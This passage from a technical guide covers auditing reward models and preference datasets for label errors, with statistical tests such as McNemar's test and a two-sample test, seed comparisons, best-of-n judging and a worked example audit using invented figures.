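Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for models that predict patients' risks. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) derives sample sizes for the calibration slope from either the desired precision or the desired chance of detecting a difference. A common rule of thumb in that field is to have at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who didn't. *External validation of clinical prediction models* finds that even twice as many can give imprecise estimates of calibration, and recommends using simulation to find the required size instead. In the example above, 200 preference pairs would be enough to detect 10% flips only about half the time.

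The table assumes that a sound reward model has a slope of 1. Many are overconfident and have a lower slope even without degradation, so a developer should compare the slope with that of the last accepted reward model trained with the same recipe, measured on the same trusted pairs.

Repairing a dataset takes more labels than diagnosing it. *CleanRM* set aside 5% of the data as clean labels to estimate the error rates, and the gains levelled off at about 60% of that amount, which would be about 3,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000.

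The same paper has some of the best evidence that a reward model's performance on trusted labels predicts the performance of policies trained with it. The researchers trained safety reward models on noisy labels with six methods, used each reward model to train two policies with GRPO, and scored the policies on three safety tests. In all six combinations of policy and test, the policies ranked in exactly the same order as their reward models' R² on clean labels. On one test, the score of a Qwen3-8B policy rose from 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model to 0.794 with the best one. Variation between training runs would normally prevent such an exact match, since two of the reward models had nearly equal R² values (0.769 and 0.771). Unlike accuracy, R² falls when predictions shrink towards the average.

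### Comparing two reward models on the same pairs

Trusted labels can also show whether a new reward model ranks pairs worse than an old one. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Here is an invented result for 500 trusted pairs:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 337 | 63 |
| **Old model wrong** | 37 | 63 |

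The old model is 80% accurate and the new one 74.8%. If they were equally good, the 100 pairs on which only one is right should split about evenly. With b = 63 and c = 37, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 26² / 100 = 6.76

The test statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual 95% threshold, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. When accuracy falls by five points and a fifth of the pairs change order, 500 trusted pairs give a 71% chance of detecting the drop. With separate test sets of 500 pairs each, the chance is 47%.

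Wu used McNemar's test to compare single DeBERTa reward models, pairing each of five trained on clean labels with each of five trained on partly flipped labels. The difference was significant in 64% of the 25 comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% or more were flipped.

That success depended on the 8,552 test pairs. On a set that large, a drop of 0.9 points with 11.3% of pairs changing order is about 2.5 standard errors, so it would be detected about 70% of the time. On 500 pairs, the same drop would be detected only about 9% of the time.

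A significant result also doesn't prove that the labels caused the difference. McNemar's test treats the two reward models as fixed, but retraining the same model with another random seed also changes its accuracy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy on a helpfulness test was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Two models from such a group would differ by 0.9 points or more between 11% and 36% of the time, even with identical labels. Wu doesn't report how often McNemar's test found a difference between two clean models, which is the figure a developer would need.

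### Training with several seeds

Repeated training measures this variation directly. The simplest version is to train three to five reward models with different seeds and count how often two of them rank a pair of responses differently. This needs no labels beyond those in the training data, and the pairs can come from the current policy.

Reward models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, on both summarisation and helpfulness. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, but partly because they made the same mistakes. Few developers can repeat pretraining, but starting from two different base models should serve a similar purpose.

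Comparisons between reward models should use rankings or margins, not raw scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models with little compute by fitting only their final layers, with 20,480 parameters in total. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4. Some of that variance could come from constant offsets, which don't affect rankings.

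Seeds also leave out part of the effect of label errors, because every run sees the same wrong labels. Training on two separate halves of the data fixes this. If two such models disagree on a share d of pairs, and their errors are normal and independent, each has a correlation with the true margins of

√cos(πd)

Disagreement on 25% of pairs gives a correlation of 0.84, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 82%. This estimate needs no test labels, but it's optimistic because errors that both models share count as agreement. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues show an off-topic, long-winded reply that every model in a group scored highly.

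A group of reward models can also help find individual wrong labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) had ten reward models score each training pair and averaged their margins. A clearly negative average suggested a wrong label, even though all ten models had trained on that label, and an average near zero suggested that the two responses were similar in quality. The larger the average margin, the more often GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label. It is sensible to read the pairs with the most negative averages first, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't give an unbiased estimate of the flip rate.

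### The two-sample test

Wu's most sensitive test compared five seeds trained on clean labels with five trained on flipped ones. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced the test in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), for questions such as whether a league's teams perform differently from one season to the next.

For each test pair, let X be the number of the k clean models that favour the first response, and Y the number of the k suspect models that do. The pair contributes

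[k(X² − X + Y² − Y) − 2(k − 1)XY] / [2k(k − 1)]

and the statistic T is the sum over all pairs. With five models on each side, X = 5 and Y = 1 contribute 1.5, while X = Y = 5 contribute nothing. If the two groups favour the first response with probabilities P and Q, the expected contribution is k(P − Q)²/2, so T averages zero when nothing has changed.

To judge whether T is large, Rastogi and colleagues pool the 2k choices for each pair, randomly split them into two new groups, and recompute T, repeating this many times. They prove that no test of this general kind can work with only one choice per pair on each side, so their test needs several seeds. McNemar's test needs only one per side because it also uses the labels.

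Wu found significant differences at every flip rate, and T rose from 97 at 10% flips to 616 at 30%. Spread over 8,552 pairs, those values imply that the test was responding to small changes on many pairs, with a typical difference between P and Q of about 7 percentage points at 10% flips and 17 at 30%.

The reported significance (p < 0.01) may be overstated. Wu used 10,000 shuffles, which suggests that the test shuffled the choices separately for each pair. That treats the choices as independent, but one reward model makes thousands of them, and a model that happens to favour long responses will do so throughout. Shuffling whole models between the groups would be safer. Ten models can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three seeds on each side, there are only 10 ways, so the test can't reach the 5% level.

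Both of Wu's tests also needed reward models trained on clean labels for comparison, which Wu acknowledges developers normally lack. Developers could instead use reward models trained on an earlier, audited batch of the same size. The tests would then detect any difference between the batches, even a harmless change in the mix of prompts, and would miss errors that both contain.

### Adding more flips

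The next check needs no clean dataset, but nobody seems to have tested it. The developer randomly flips a further share δ of the labels, retrains the reward model and measures how much the margins fall.

A label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two processes flips it, so the total flip rate is ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε), or equivalently

1 − 2ε_total = (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2δ)

For near ties, the margin is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the original error rate. Randomly flipping a further fraction δ of the labels multiplies that margin by 1 − 2δ whatever ε is, so the change gives no information about ε. Pairs on which annotators are almost unanimous are informative because their margins are limited mainly by the errors already present. With 2% errors, the margin for a unanimous pair is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. Flipping another 10% of labels raises the error rate to 11.6% and reduces the margin to 2.03,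 which is 52% of its original size. With 20% errors to begin with, the same flips reduce the margin from 1.39 to 1.05, which is 75% of its original size.

| Errors already in the data | Margin kept after 10% added flips, unanimous pairs | Pairs with p = 0.9 | Pairs with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 71% | 80% |
| 5% | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 75% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% | 77% | 80% |

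A reward model trained on a cleaner dataset should lose more of its margin when extra labels are flipped. Testing this would require training models on at least three seeds with the extra flips and three without, then comparing their margins on a few hundred near-unanimous pairs that none of them trained on.

Reward margins are a poor way to choose those pairs, because *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predict similar differences in reward for pairs that annotators dispute and pairs they agree on. The pairs should come from the check for definite faults or from repeated votes, which the four datasets that Fang and colleagues used already have.

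The proposal has a close relative in statistics called simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, which Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006), in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, extended to wrong labels. It adds more and more errors, tracks how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be with none. For random flips, SIMEX replaces the factor 1 − 2ε with

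(1 − 2ε)^(1 + λ)

where λ = 0 is the data as they stand, larger values add errors, and λ = −1 removes them all. But choosing how many labels to flip for each λ requires knowing ε. The added-noise test works in the other direction, using the fall in margin to estimate ε. It can do so only by assuming that the true preference on the chosen pairs is close to unanimous.

The table can be reconciled with Shen and colleagues, who took a faster collapse of predictions towards 0.5 as a sign of noisier labels. They looked at how close the probabilities were to 0.5, not at the proportion of the margin lost. A prediction of 0.80 falls below 0.70 after about 17% added flips, while one of 0.98 takes about 29%. The noisier dataset falls below 0.70 first because its predictions start closer to 0.5. A clean dataset with many pairs of nearly equal quality would do the same, so a fast collapse can't show whether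 labels are wrong or annotators honestly disagree.

The added-noise test probably wouldn't give accurate flip rates. Going from 10% to 20% errors changes the margin kept by only six percentage points, so a small departure from an ideal fit would cause a large error in the estimate. The margins of Wu's Gemma models shrank less than an ideal fit predicts, and the difference was more than twice that. The test also assumes that errors are equally common everywhere, while Pan and colleagues argue that they concentrate on ambiguous prompts. At best, the test would estimate the flip rate on clear pairs, and people can estimate that rate by reading 300 of them. The test may be most useful for datasets in a language or specialism that the developer's staff can't read.

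### Selected responses and a short training run

None of these checks measures harm to the user. To measure it, a developer can sample 64 responses to each prompt, use the old and new reward models to pick the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and have an independent judge compare the picks.

The judge should not have been trained on the same preference data as the reward model it evaluates. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge but worried that it would make the same errors as the models under test, so they added a separate language model, PaLM 2. It compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and they took the majority verdict. No judge is needed when answers can be checked. Frick and colleagues plotted how often reward models picked a correct answer as the number of samples grew to 32, and recorded the peak and the final value. If the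 final value is below the peak, picking from more samples has started to lower accuracy, which happened with many reward models on coding problems.

Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% probability takes about 800 prompts. Coste and colleagues used roughly 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. At that rate, 64 responses to each of 800 prompts would take about three GPU hours. The test detects random label noise poorly, because flipping 10% of labels at random probably reduces the gain from selection by only a few per cent. It is better at detecting a reward model that has learned a serious bias, provided the judge doesn't have the same bias.

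The last check is a short policy-gradient run with each reward model. The runs start from the same policy, use the same prompts and have standardised scores. The developer saves checkpoints and has the judge compare policies that have moved a similar distance from the starting policy.

A strong KL penalty can hide reward model degradation. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels and trained a policy with a single reward model. They needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty also made the final policy noticeably worse. The test run should therefore use the intended penalty and, if the budget allows, be repeated with a smaller one. Policy scores vary so much between runs that each reward model needs at least two seeds.

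### What each check can detect

| Check | Random flips | Flips on close calls | Bias that annotators share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on clear pairs | Measures the rate directly | Misses them | Finds it only where it overrides a definite fault | Follows from sampling |
| Calibration slope, trusted labels | Rises | May change little | Often falls, because confident predictions are wrong | Theory; no direct test with flipped labels |
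| McNemar's test, trusted labels | Needs thousands of pairs at 10% flips | Detects them if enough pairs change order | Detects it if the checkers don't share it | Tested with random flips |
| Disagreement between seeds or halves | Probably rises | Probably rises | Misses it | Indirect |
| Two-sample test | Detected at 10% with five seeds | Should detect them | Detects it if the comparison models lack it | Tested with random flips |
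| Added flips | Estimates the rate | Misses them | Misses it | Untested |
| Best-of-n with an independent judge | Small loss | Depends on how close the best responses are | Detects it if the judge doesn't share it | Tested with flipped labels |
| Short training run | Slower or less stable progress | Uncertain | Detects it if the run is long enough | Tested with flipped labels |

### A worked audit

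Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on 100,000 new pairs using the same recipe as before. The results below are invented. The steps are ordered from least to most resource-intensive.

1. **Compare existing scores.** This costs nothing. On the old test pairs, accuracy has gone from 70% to 69%, but the mean margin is down by a quarter. Nothing in the recipe explains that, so the developer checks the labels.

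2. **Read 300 clear pairs.** This takes two people a few days. Of the 300 labels, 24 are wrong, and 18 of those are among the 60 pairs from one export file. The error rate is 30% in that file and 2.5% elsewhere. The developer keeps the reward model out of policy training and looks for a bug in the export script.

3. **Collect 500 trusted labels.** The calibration slope is 1.3, with a confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.55, compared with 1.0 for the previous reward model. In McNemar's test, 31 pairs favour the old model and 26 the new one, which gives a statistic of 0.44. The margins have shrunk, but the change in accuracy could be anything from a four-point loss to a two-point gain. That is too uncertain to approve the model, so the developer tests its selections.

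4. **Run best-of-64 on 800 prompts.** The judge prefers the old model's picks 52% of the time, with an interval of 48.5% to 55.5%. The new model can stay in use for best-of-n selection while the developer repairs the data.

5. **Correct the file and retrain.** This costs one reward-model training run. The slope on the same trusted pairs returns to about 1.0, so the repaired model becomes the candidate. If the slope had stayed at 1.3, the developer would have trained several seeds on each batch, to see whether the difference was larger than ordinary variation between runs.

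6. **Train a policy briefly with the candidate and with the previous reward model.** The developer goes ahead with full training only if the judge rates the candidate's policy at least as highly at the same KL divergence, and its rating is still rising when the run ends. If the proxy reward rises while the judge's rating falls, the developer reads the highest-scoring responses to find out what the reward model is overrating.
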